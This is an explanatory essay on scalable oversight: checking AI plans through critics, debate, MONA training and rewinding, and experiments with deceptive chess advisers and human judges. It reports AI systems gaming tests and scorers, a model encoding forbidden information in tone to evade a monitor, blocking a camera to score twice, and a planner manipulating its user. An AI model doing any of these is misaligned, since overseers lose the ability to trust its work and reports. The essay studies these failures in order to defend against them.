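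Mathematics should be among the easiest fields to check, but even there an AI system could produce more than people can read. Suppose it produced 720 manuscripts at once, some with a proof in Lean, a language in which a program can verify every step. For those, a reader would still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem the manuscript claims, but this is usually much less work than following the proof. If an expert needed a week to check each manuscript by hand, checking all 720 would take one person almost 14 years. The output would be checkable in principle, as in the Tower of Hanoi, but without Lean proofs most of it might go unread.

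### Chess players with dishonest advisers

Experiments could measure how well people judge advice from someone much more capable who may be lying. Chess is convenient for this because computers play far better than people and every game has a clear result.

Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, proposed an experiment with four AI players. One, the advisee, plays against an opponent of about the same strength. Before each move it receives a message from an adviser much stronger than both. The adviser is either friendly or wants the advisee to lose, and the advisee knows the probability of each but not which one it has. The designers set this probability so that always following the advice would be worse than always ignoring it, so the advisee can benefit only if it can tell good advice from bad. After the AI players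 had trained, people could take the advisee's place.

The main measurement would be how low the chance of having a friendly adviser can fall before advice becomes useless. If the advisee ignored advice whenever that chance was below 40%, that would be worse news than if it did so only below 20%. To test whether advice had any influence, the advisee would first choose a move, then either keep it or switch to one the adviser had suggested.

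Miller and colleagues point out that following advice doesn't always require understanding it. If a prize is behind one of ten doors and only the adviser knows which, the advisee should follow the advice if the chance that the adviser is friendly is above 10%. Someone who is about to lose a chess game has a similar reason to risk following advice. The experiment would have to exclude these cases because they don't test the advisee's judgement.

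A friendly adviser would also struggle, because its best move might look absurd to a weaker player and a hostile adviser could offer the same reassurances. The friendly adviser might do better to suggest a weaker move that the player can understand. Requiring people to understand a plan before approving it could likewise force an honest planner to hold back its best ideas.

The proposal contained no results, but a small group of volunteers tried a version with people in 2023. Zane organised *Deception Chess*, in which three stronger players advised a weaker one against a computer. Two of the advisers were secretly trying to make the weaker player lose. They all discussed the moves in a group chat and had three hours for the whole game. Zane later wrote that he never ran more than two games.

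| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Advised player | Alex, roughly 800–900 on the US rating scale | Max, new to chess |
| Advisers | Roughly 1500–1600 on the same scale | Roughly 1900 on Chess.com |
| Result | Won | Lost |
| Identified the liars? | No, gave 70% to a liar being the honest one | Yes, after learning that there were two |

Alex won by judging each move and avoiding positions that looked risky. He found evaluating the suggestions much easier than thinking of good moves himself, which fits Christiano's claim. But the liars had hardly begun to deceive him when the game ended. One of them, Aphyer, gave mostly honest advice to win Alex's trust and planned to betray him later, but the computer played so badly that he never got the chance. Aphyer did invent a worry that the honest adviser's suggestion might get Alex's queen trapped. Computer analysis later showed that the danger was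 real, so the lie may have saved the game. Near the end, the honest adviser recommended a pawn move that he thought would win simply, but Alex found it suspicious and rejected it.

Max lost his game. His decisive mistake was to capture a rook, as one of the liars suggested, although the honest adviser insisted that this was a terrible blunder. He was running out of time and made the capture immediately. He was also confused about chess notation and made at least one move by accident. The advisers found it hard to discuss more than a move or two ahead with him, so they argued from general principles, and the honest one had more trouble justifying his advice. This suggests that a larger gap in skill favours the liars, but a beginner short of time might have lost even with three honest advisers.

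People have more time to think about a single position than they do in a whole game. In *AI debate*, Willis (2023) wrote arguments for two imaginary AI advisers, one of them deceptive, and invited readers to choose between their moves. All three readers who posted a choice for the first position picked the weaker move, including one rated 2100. Willis admitted that the two moves were close in strength and that his explanations could have been better, so this is only slight evidence about deception.

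In the second position, readers could question the advisers, with Willis answering for both. One reader asked several detailed questions and pretended to have rejected both suggestions to see how the advisers would react. He was 75% confident in the deceptive adviser by the end. Its move left him about two pawns behind according to a chess program, while the honest adviser's move would have put him two pawns ahead. Even the moves he had mentioned as a bluff would have kept the game level. The deceptive adviser had mentioned the strongest reply in its opening statement and claimed that it failed. The reader believed this and asked about other replies instead. When he saw the computer's analysis afterwards, he still couldn't tell after six moves why his position was lost.

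## What goes wrong when plans are chosen because they pass the check?

Unlike the dishonest adviser in the last chess position, a planner can mislead the reader without meaning to if it searches through many plans and submits the one that the checker rates highest.

Suppose a garage wants a cheaper way to run its spray booth. A program drafts plans, a checker scores them, and the garage adopts the highest-scoring one. The checker ranks almost every draft correctly, but one draft in 10,000 is bad and still scores above every good one. A test on 500 ordinary drafts would have only a 5% chance of including one of these, so the checker would probably look perfect.

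The checker is wrong about one ordinary draft in 10,000. A search over 1,000 drafts finds at least one such draft with probability 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 9.5%. The probability is 63% with 10,000 drafts and 99.995% with 100,000. Whenever the search finds such a plan, the garage adopts it because it is at the top of the list, so after a large search the checker is almost always wrong about the plan the garage adopts.

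Some searching is worthwhile because it also finds better good plans. Suppose the best good plan saves another $1,000 each time the number of drafts doubles, and a bad plan costs $1 million.

| Drafts | Saving from the best good plan | Chance of adopting a bad plan | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | 0.01% | −$100 |
| 16 | $4,000 | 0.16% | about +$2,400 |
| 1,024 | $10,000 | 9.7% | about −$88,000 |
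| 131,072 | $17,000 | over 99.99% | about −$1,000,000 |

The garage does best with about 16 drafts. The checker's scores give no hint of this, because the top score keeps rising.

Similar things happen when a language model writes several answers and a scoring model picks one ("best-of-N"). According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), earlier experiments commonly found that quality rose and then fell as the number of answers grew, and combining several scoring models reduced the problem without removing it. Quality can also keep rising, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, according to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). The pattern depends on which kinds of answers get the very highest scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) derives the number of answers at which right and wrong ones balance,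 using only the distribution of scores.

Even a checker whose errors are small and average zero tends to overrate the plan it scores highest. Suppose ten plans are equally good and each score is off by a random amount of up to 10 points in either direction. The highest score will be about 8 points too high on average, because it belongs to the plan with the largest error in its favour. Economists call this the winner's curse. One response is to pick at random among the high-scoring plans, favouring the higher ones, so that a single error doesn't settle the choice. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that this helped only modestly when researchers tried it on robots choosing between 75 possible actions.

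### Siren worlds

Stuart Armstrong's *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014) applies this argument to the largest possible plan, a whole future for humanity. Armstrong first imagines an evil superintelligent AI that people have confined. It designs future worlds, shows them to a human judge, and honestly brings about whichever one the judge approves. The AI is free only to choose which worlds to show.

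Such an AI would design what Armstrong calls a *siren world*, which looks irresistible when inspected but hides terrible suffering. The judge might find this world strange at first, then slowly come to feel that it reveals what they had always valued, and find an answer to every doubt. The suffering would be outside the tiny part of the universe that the judge can inspect.

Armstrong then removes the evil AI from the argument. If the AI could design such a world, that world was already possible, so an honest search through all possible worlds for the one that looks best would find it too.

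Armstrong thinks the winner would more likely be a *marketing world* than a good world or a siren world, even if good worlds outnumber siren worlds because a siren world also needs machinery to hide its suffering. A marketing world is the one that most impresses the judge. It isn't designed to hide evil, but it may be terrible in every respect that doesn't affect the impression. He compares a world of happy people who live as they please with a world of puppets that can be made to display any feeling. If an outside observer scores both for visible happiness, the puppets will win, because happy people don't spend all day proving that they are happy.

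Adding more checks makes the search less likely to choose a bad plan, as using several scoring models does, but it still selects plans for how well they do on the checks. If a plan has to pass a review of its summary, an automated test and a human inspection, the search looks for the plan that does best on all three.

Armstrong's remedies all involve less optimisation:

- Choose at random among the worlds that the judge would call acceptable.
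- Search only a small random sample. A thousand worlds would probably include no siren or marketing world, but he guesses that finding a good one would take at least a trillion.
- Take the first acceptable world that the search comes across, which a reader suggested and Armstrong preferred to his small sample.
- Search only the results of, say, 25 important yes-or-no decisions. This gives 2^25, or about 33 million worlds, and they are more likely to include a good one than a random sample is. None of the decisions may involve switching on an AI that itself aims to impress the judge.

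In the garage example, taking the first acceptable plan helps a lot, but only if good plans are common. If one draft in 100 is good enough to accept and one in 10,000 is bad but impressive enough to be accepted, the first acceptable draft is bad about 1% of the time, however many drafts the program could have written. If only one draft in a million is good, and bad ones are as common as before, the first acceptable draft is bad about 99% of the time.

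A reader objected that nobody can search through universes, so we could never be misled by a siren world. Armstrong replied that people might well ask an AI to simulate the consequences of its choice, glance at the result and approve it. This is ordinary plan checking, and it has the same problem on a smaller scale.

### Pressure from training and from the user

Armstrong's search happens while the planner works on a request, so a user could in principle limit it. Training can build in the same bias long beforehand. Suppose developers train a planner on a checker's verdicts, and the checker scores plans slightly higher if they have a long section on safety. Over many thousands of training plans, the planner learns to write long safety sections whether or not the plans are safe. It can learn this without aiming to fool the checker. After training, it may produce a single draft for each request,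 with no search for the user to limit.

A check that scores well on ordinary plans can still fail when plans are chosen because they pass it. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked once a model was training against it.

Current systems do find ways to satisfy a scorer without doing the task. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. By cheating, METR means exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. The estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these cases:

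| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It adds that the wording of prompts and instructions may affect how often a model cheats, and the evaluation doesn't establish whether training on similar scorers caused the behaviour. It does show how poorly a score can reflect the work it is supposed to measure. METR also found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see. If a later model showed much less of it, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection, so a drop in detected failures is hard to interpret.

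The pressure can also come from a planner that gains by influencing its user. Yudkowsky, in *User manipulation*, argues that this is the default for any system whose goals depend on what people do. Suppose a planner's goal is to complete whatever the administrator asks for. It predicts a 60% chance of success if she asks it to move the whole server, and 95% if she asks it to move one folder. It is therefore more likely to achieve its goal if it persuades her to ask for less, perhaps by exaggerating the risks of a full move. The planner isn't trying to harm her, and the task she approves may be safe. But her approval is now partly a result of the planner's influence, so the check is less independent. Unlike the other two routes, this one requires a planner that predicts how its words will affect its user.

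### Persuasive proposals that are wrong

In an online discussion in 2022, critics raised this problem with Jan Leike's hope that AI systems could do safety research while people judge the results. They said that training an AI to write proposals that reviewers like would also reward proposals that fool the reviewers.

One participant illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose 2^200 possible texts would look to a reviewer like promising proposals for making AI safe, and 2^100 of them are correct. A system that picks one of the promising texts at random has a 2^−100 chance of being right, which is practically zero. More careful review helps, but perhaps not enough. If 2^150 proposals could still convince an expert after five years of thought, there would be about 10^15 convincing proposals for every correct one. Taking the first acceptable proposal wouldn't help, because correct proposals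 are far rarer in this example than convincing wrong ones.

A defender of Leike's approach replied that the same count applies to proposals that people write, yet people produce good research. The count assumes a random draw from everything persuasive, whereas human researchers mostly try to be right. But training on approval might take away that aim. Reviewers of a colleague's paper mainly have to catch honest mistakes, which nobody has selected for being hard to notice.

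The participants also disagreed about what careful expert review would catch. The defender accepted that fooling someone is easier than doing good work if the review is short. With a long review and well-informed critics, he expected good work to fairly quickly become the easier way to pass. A sceptic answered that people are too easily convinced by informal arguments, and gave philosophy and cryptography as examples. Cryptographers spent far more effort learning to recognise a good cipher than designing AES, the standard one, and they still can't prove that AES is secure. The defender thought recognising an attack on a cipher was still easier than inventing one. That may be true, but a reviewer can only recognise an attack on a bad proposal after someone has invented it.

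Leike himself doubted that reviewers would reject every bad proposal, although he wasn't sure they would fail with the first systems capable of useful safety research. He pointed out that rejecting many good proposals would be acceptable, since the AI can always write more. His main hope was to give the reviewers AI assistance. The counting argument seems too pessimistic about a system that mostly imitates honest researchers, but it seems more convincing the longer developers train that system for approval.

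### Rewarding each step instead of the result

*MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), proposes a way to train a system on approval without teaching it long schemes that its overseer can't detect. The method changes which rewards can influence which actions.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training strengthens an action at step i according to that step's reward plus the later rewards it leads to:

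r_i + γr_(i+1) + γ²r_(i+2) + …

Here γ is the weight on each later step. An early action can therefore earn its reward by preparing a trick that pays off later, even if the overseer doesn't understand the connection. MONA cuts the sum off after the first step and adds an approval term:

r_i + A_i

A_i is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be, made without seeing its results. The system can still learn to carry out long plans, but only by taking steps that already look sensible to the overseer.

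Suppose an AI first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The overseer rewards tests for being correct but doesn't check how much they cover, so thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9. The program then earns 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1.0 on the trivial ones. In ordinary training with γ = 1, the thorough tests lead to a total of 1.5 and the trivial tests to 1.9, so the AI learns to write trivial tests. With MONA, the test-writing step is trained only on its own reward, which is 0.9 either way, so the program's higher score on trivial tests gives the AI no reason to prefer them.

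Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. They told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start so that training had room to improve it. After ordinary training, the model wrote simple tests, passed them and did poorly on separate high-quality tests. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on the separate ones, although both versions received the same rewards.

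A second experiment used invented loan applications. In the data, an applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. The model had to rewrite each application without mentioning nationality, then make a decision from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the rewritten text. After ordinary training, the model almost never triggered the monitor but still scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. With MONA, the model scored about as well as cash flow alone allowed, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect its performance.

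The monitor may not have taught the model to hide its reasoning. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding open mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still used the hidden code. They suspect it was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

The third environment was a small grid in which an AI had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected the block going in. With ordinary training and a long enough horizon, the AI learned to obstruct the camera's view with one block and score twice. In a version that used a neural network, the AI did this in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training. With MONA, it never did this and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

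### What MONA gives up

A MONA system won't learn a brilliant strategy if its overseer can't see the point of the steps. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they think people can still notice and fix most tricks before they do serious harm.

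MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The paper's formal analysis shows that the AI still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current action, for example by making that action sound better than it is. In a post that accompanies the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue that MONA is still progress, because a single step is easier to judge and can do less damage. That depends on keeping the steps small, and nobody knows how small is small enough for a very capable system. They add that there are no guarantees, because the steps that look best to people might happen to lead to a disaster, or the AI might have acquired goals of its own and use one step to commit itself to them.

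The approval also must not depend on results. One test based approval on what a frozen copy of the model would decide after reading the rewritten loan application. The AI learned to influence the copy through its tone, and the trick returned. A prediction market could cause the same problem. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the rewriting without knowing why the reward would be high.

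One reader of the post asked whether the AI would just learn to impress its judges at every step. One reply used the example of an AI booking a restaurant table. The overseer might carelessly approve a click on the menu, but would then approve going back and clicking on the booking link, so small mistakes would mostly waste time. Another reply was that approval of a single step is harder to exploit than approval of a week's work. Both replies are plausible for systems near human ability, but they are less reassuring for a planner that can make any single step look good.

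The follow-up evidence is thin. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) used the published data to confirm the grid results, then replaced the original experiment's perfect approval with approval from a simple program trained on examples. The best run had no cheating, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and warns that an AI that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat.

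MONA also changes only how a planner is trained. If a company trained a planner with MONA and then searched 100,000 of its plans for the one with the highest approval, the search would bring back the problem from the spray booth.

### Keeping a second check in reserve

A simpler precaution is to keep one check out of training and search, so that neither can adapt to it. Suppose only one in ten of a company's training methods produces a sound planner, and the company has a test that 90% of sound planners and 10% of unsound ones pass. If it uses the test only at the end, 9% of planners are sound and pass, and another 9% are unsound and pass, so a planner that passes has a 50% chance of being sound. If the company instead trains on the test and every planner learns to pass it, sound or not, a planner that passes has only a 10% chance of being sound.

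Training on a good test can still be worthwhile, because it may also make more planners sound. If it raised the share of sound planners from 10% to 60%, the company would be better off training on the test, even though it could then learn nothing from whether a planner passed. Whether to do so depends on whether it is easier for a planner to become sound or to appear sound, and the company may have no way to find out if it has trained on its only independent test.

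A reserve check also protects less well if the company asks for a new draft after each rejection, because the check then becomes part of the search. If it catches 90% of bad plans and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten bad drafts gets through is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

A check can become unreliable more quickly when people use each pass or fail to guide their next attempt, because 20 verdicts can then lead to any of about a million (2^20) different versions of a plan. Suppose each bad version, considered alone, has a one-in-a-billion chance of passing by luck. After 20 verdicts, the chance of a lucky pass is only guaranteed to be no more than about one in 1,000, and after 30 there is no guarantee.

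Statisticians have the same problem with data set aside to confirm a result. In an experiment in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), an analyst used such data to help choose variables and then to test the finished model, and the model looked better than it was. Until then, the only known safe approach in general was to collect fresh data whenever a new question depended on earlier answers. The paper proposes a "reusable holdout", which limits how much each answer reveals about the data and so can be used for longer, though not indefinitely. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses it can handle grows with the square of the amount of data, so ten times as much data allows about 100 times as many.

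A statistician may be able to get fresh data easily, but a company can't easily invent a new independent check for every plan. It can keep a check useful for longer by using it rarely, revealing only whether a plan passed, and investigating the planner after a failure before asking for another draft.

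## Can other AI systems help a weaker checker?

Leike hoped that AI systems would help reviewers, so that people wouldn't have to judge persuasive proposals alone. A helper can look for flaws in a plan, divide the plan into smaller parts, or argue against the planner in front of a judge. A person, or a weaker program that people trust, still makes the decision, so the help is useful only if it leaves the checker with a question it can answer.

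### Critics and smaller parts

When a critic points out a possible flaw, the checker only has to test that claim instead of finding the flaw alone. The buyer of the single-hose air conditioner didn't think to ask where the replacement air comes from, but would probably have understood the answer. In a 2022 OpenAI study, people looking for flaws in summaries found about 50% more when they could also read a language model's criticisms.

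A critic's failure to find a flaw is harder to interpret. Suppose 10% of plans are bad, and the critic spots the flaw in 80% of those and never objects to a good plan. Then about 2% of the plans it accepts are bad (0.02 out of 0.92). The figure is higher if the planner has searched for plans that this critic accepts, and it doesn't apply if the critic hides what it finds. A critic that is rewarded for every objection may also invent some, and a checker who can't tell which ones are real will reject good plans.

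Another way to help a weaker checker is to divide the plan and give each part to a different person or AI system. Suppose the server move has 1,000 commands. One command pauses the nightly backup, and another, 600 lines later, erases the old disks. Each is reasonable alone, but if the copying fails in between, the company loses its data. Someone therefore has to check that the parts are safe together. If the commands are put into groups of ten, the groups into larger groups of ten, and so on, this takes 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 further checks, each based on ten short summaries. These checks can still miss the problem if a summary leaves out the paused backup.

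In 2020, William Saunders and his colleagues ran experiments in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some bad arguments, but they often disagreed about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

### A debate about a million steps

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge who is weaker than both picks the winner. The judge doesn't have to examine the whole plan, because each side has a reason to point to the exact place where the other is wrong.

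Suppose a planner proposes 1,048,576 commands (2^20) for a power grid in which no line may ever carry more than its limit. A record shows the load on every line and whether any line has gone over its limit so far. One AI system, the defender, claims that after the last command the record will show no overload, and another, the challenger, claims that it will show one.

1. Both sides agree on the record at the start and disagree about the record at the end.
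2. The judge asks each side for the record halfway through, after command 524,288.
3. If their answers differ, the dispute is about the first half. If their answers match, it is about the second half.
4. The judge repeats this with the half that remains, which shrinks to 262,144 commands, then 131,072, and so on.

After 20 halvings, one command is left. Both sides agree on the record before it but not on the record after it. For example, they might agree that line 9, which has a limit of 100 megawatts, carries 80 before the command closes switch 14. The defender says the line will then carry 95 megawatts, and the challenger says 110. The judge works out this one step to decide the debate.

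An honest side wins because it always gives the true record. Each remaining stretch therefore starts from a true record and ends with the liar's false one. The last stretch covers a single command, and the liar's claim about that command is false.

This only works if several things are true:

- The two sides can break down every disputed claim until it is small enough to judge. Here they can, because the grid's state after each command depends only on its state before it.
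- The judge has a correct rule for what one command does. If the rule leaves out the heat in the cables, both sides will argue about the wrong grid.
- At least one side is honest and can calculate the record at any point.
- The judge gets the last step right.

The last requirement is stricter than it looks because a liar can choose which command the judge ends up checking. It gives true records up to that command and false ones after it, and the halving leads the judge there. If the judge misjudges one command in 10,000, the plan contains about 105 such commands, and a liar that knows which they are can try to place its false claim at one of them. A judge who is right on 99.99% of ordinary commands could therefore decide most debates wrongly.

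Irving and his colleagues also proved that debate could, in theory, let a judge who can only do a moderate amount of work settle any problem in PSPACE, provided both sides argue perfectly. These problems include whether any plan reaches a given goal. With a written proof from a single adviser, the same judge could only settle problems in NP.

"AI safety via debate" also tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of an image and was right 59.4% of the time when those pixels were chosen at random. When two AI systems argued for different digits and took turns choosing the pixels, the judge's accuracy rose to 88.9%.

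### When neither side can find the flaw

The 2018 theorem assumes both sides have unlimited computing power. Real systems have limited computing power, so they may be unable to find the mistake in an argument even when they can detect that the argument is wrong. Beth Barnes described this as the *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after it came up in debate experiments.

The number that Cole factored in 1903, 2^67 − 1, is a good example. Édouard Lucas had shown in 1876 that it wasn't prime, but his method didn't give its factors. In a debate in 1900, a liar could claim that the number is prime. Any number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, in this case about 12 billion. The liar divides the numbers up to 12 billion into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The honest side knows that one of these claims is false but has to guess which one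 to challenge. The liar then divides the chosen range into ten, and after 11 rounds a single number is left. The judge divides by it, finds a remainder and declares the liar right. The honest side had about a one in 12 billion chance of ending at the factor 193,707,721.

A computer can now factor this number almost instantly, but no known method is fast enough for a product of two large primes with several hundred digits each. Plans can raise the same problem. A planner might defend a new drug by claiming, for each of 1,000 proteins in the body, that the drug doesn't disturb it. If animals that take the drug fall ill, the challenger has good reason to think one of these claims is false, but it may not know which.

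One solution, from 2024, has the planner write out its whole argument in a form that people could check. An honest side can then win with a realistic amount of computation, but the planner has to justify every line of a long plan in advance.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to keep the argument short. A *prover* breaks its claim into smaller claims. An *estimator* states how likely each one is to be true, without having to find the false one. The prover then picks one probability and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that claim. At the last level, a person judges the claim. The prover gains if it was right about the direction of the estimator's error and loses if it was wrong, and larger errors count for more.

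In the example with ten ranges, the estimator can report that exactly one claim is false and give each claim a 90% chance of being true. Suppose the prover challenges one of these probabilities as too low but can't locate the factor. Nine times out of ten the claim is true and the prover gains 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and one time in ten it is false and the prover loses 0.9. The average is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so on average the prover gains nothing from an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

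But a dishonest estimator can use the same trick against an honest prover. Suppose the number is prime, but the estimator still gives each claim a probability of 90%. It is then completely wrong about the number even though its error on each claim is small. It can spread its doubt again at the next level, where each error may be only 0.01. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore raise the stakes at each level and require the honest prover's argument to be *stable*. If each supporting claim becomes false with probability at most ε, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε. A small ρ means the conclusion doesn't depend much on any one claim.

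For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong before they lost their majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. If a conclusion depends on 1,000 claims all being true, ρ is 1,000.

If the argument has d levels, an honest prover that can answer every smaller question earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average. A dishonest prover can't do that well in general, even with an unstable argument, so when the method errs, it tends to reject a good argument rather than accept a bad one. The guarantee is an average over many questions, so it is weaker for any one plan. The 2026 version of the proof corrects an error in how the original theorem defined stability.

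The million-command plan is a hard case for this method. The plan is safe only if both halves are safe, which makes ρ = 2, and it has 20 levels, so an honest prover is sure of an advantage of only 1/2^21, or about one two-millionth. To detect such a small advantage, the estimator may have to do work on the order of two million squared, which is over four trillion. Checking all million commands would take less work. The method is more useful when many pieces of evidence support the same conclusion, such as overlapping tests of a program. When one bad step is enough to make a plan unsafe, ordinary halving is better, provided the two sides can calculate what happens at each step.

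### Questioning a planner that can't remember

Debate needs one honest side, and people may not have an honest AI system. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) shows that the checker can sometimes manage with a single planner that may be lying. The checker saves a copy of the planner's state, asks a question, restores the saved copy and asks a different question. The planner has no memory of the first question, so it can't adjust its second answer to fit its first.

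The method is for long calculations that depend on outside answers, such as human judgements or entries in a database. It assumes the result is *robust*, meaning it would stay the same even if a certain share of those answers changed. Suppose a planner claims that a new bus network would help most of a city's 1,000 neighbourhoods, when it would really help only 200. To support its claim, the planner has to lie about at least 301 neighbourhoods. If the checker picks 80 at random and finds out the truth about each, the chance of missing every lie is less than 0.7^80, or about four in ten trillion.

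The planner has to encode its calculation so that a single false step affects many parts of the encoded version. A few random checks are then likely to expose the false step, even if the calculation itself isn't robust.

Guan and colleagues tested the method with the same kind of six-pixel judge as in the 2018 experiment. A program showed the judge up to 67 million sets of six pixels from one image and took a majority vote of its answers on a proposed digit. For the largest votes, the checker looked up about 80 of the judge's answers and needed 12% of the time a full count would have taken. The planner needed about 60 times as long as a full count. Guan and colleagues point out that their test was easy, since they chose images with robust results and, for a simple majority, the checker could have sampled about 80 answers without any planner.

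The guarantee fails if the planner can leave itself a note somewhere the checker doesn't rewind, such as a file on another computer. It also doesn't cover a verdict that depends on a single answer. For example, if people have to judge each of the million commands and only one is dangerous, 80 random checks have less than a 0.01% chance of including it.

### How many checks a person would need

A person may also make mistakes while checking. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) account for these mistakes in their calculations in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. In their main example, a language model plans a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that Lee's two sessions don't overlap, then picks one at random and asks the model for the entries that show the schedule meets it. The organiser compares these entries with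 the original records and rejects the schedule after a single failure.

Let p be the chance that a properly done check exposes a bad plan, and c the chance that the organiser does the check properly. The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by

1/(1 − cp).

If the organiser accepts the schedule only when the evidence reaches 20, a bad schedule has at most a 5% chance of being accepted, no matter how the model answers. The organiser can also follow up on anything suspicious, as long as enough of the checks remain random.

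With 100 requirements and one conflict, p is 0.01. If c is 0.9, each passed check multiplies the evidence by only about 1.009, so the organiser needs 332 passed checks. Zhang and colleagues compare this with a budget of 20 checks, which is far too small. Going through the whole list twice would be quicker. It takes 200 checks and misses the conflict only 1% of the time if the organiser's mistakes are independent. Using 332 checks also makes the organiser more likely to reject a good schedule, because a single mistake may be enough. The chance of making no mistakes in 332 checks is 0.9^332, which is practically zero.

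Random checks do much better when each one has a good chance of exposing a mistake. For example, if a model multiplies two large tables of numbers, a quick random test can catch a wrong product at least half the time. Using invented figures for human reliability, Zhang and colleagues compare five of these tests with doing the whole multiplication by hand, for the same total effort. A wrong product gets through the five tests at most 3.3% of the time, compared with 6.2% for the full multiplication, because a person makes fewer mistakes on small tasks. However, a correct product is slightly more likely to fail the five tests than the full multiplication.

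In the study's simulations, one language model defended an answer and another questioned it. No people took part, and the simulations left out the random checks that the guarantee requires. The table shows how often the second model accepted the first model's original answer. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam is even harder.

| Questions | Model that answers | Model that checks | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
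|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.9% | 66.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 4.4% | 54.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 25.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.9% | 73.5% |

On the harder questions, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was correct. It was better at resisting deliberate deception on the science questions. It accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers that Sonnet was instructed to defend, or 9.1% when Sonnet was also told that it was arguing with a smaller model.

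### Experiments with weaker judges

The early experiments on debate were encouraging. In 2023, Julian Michael and his colleagues asked people questions about stories they couldn't read. These judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people who had read the story, and 74% of the time after talking to a single adviser who might be lying. In 2024, Akbir Khan and his colleagues used language models as the debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time and weaker language models 76% of the time, compared with 60% and 48% without help.

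The single adviser in this kind of experiment argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees scores only 50%. Real planners would usually be right more often. When Zachary Kenton and his colleagues let the adviser choose which answer to defend and used weak language models as judges, debate had no consistent advantage overall, though it still helped when the adviser was wrong.

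In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this more realistic case with people. In their first experiment, 192 participants each answered four questions about law, medicine or Lojban, an invented language. They could question a language model that had originally answered three of the four correctly.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People before talking to the model | 55% |
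| People after talking to the model | 71% |
| The model alone | 75% |

Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, much like a very short debate. They were right more often than the other half when the model's original answer was wrong, but not significantly more often overall. In 72 conversations, participants rejected a wrong answer and got the question right. In 40 of these, they had caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from its replies. A deceptive planner that stayed consistent would be harder to catch.

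In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half the freelancers also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that might help them check its answer. The group with the list was right 73% of the time and the group without it 74%. The experts who reviewed GPT-4's questions thought only about 40% were likely to be useful.

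People in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that finding support for any of its claims made people trust its conclusion. Ten other people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answer. They were right 73% of the time on average, and two of them did better than all 106 people in the main experiment. This group is too small to prove much, but the result suggests having some checkers write down what they expect from a plan before they see the planner's case for it.

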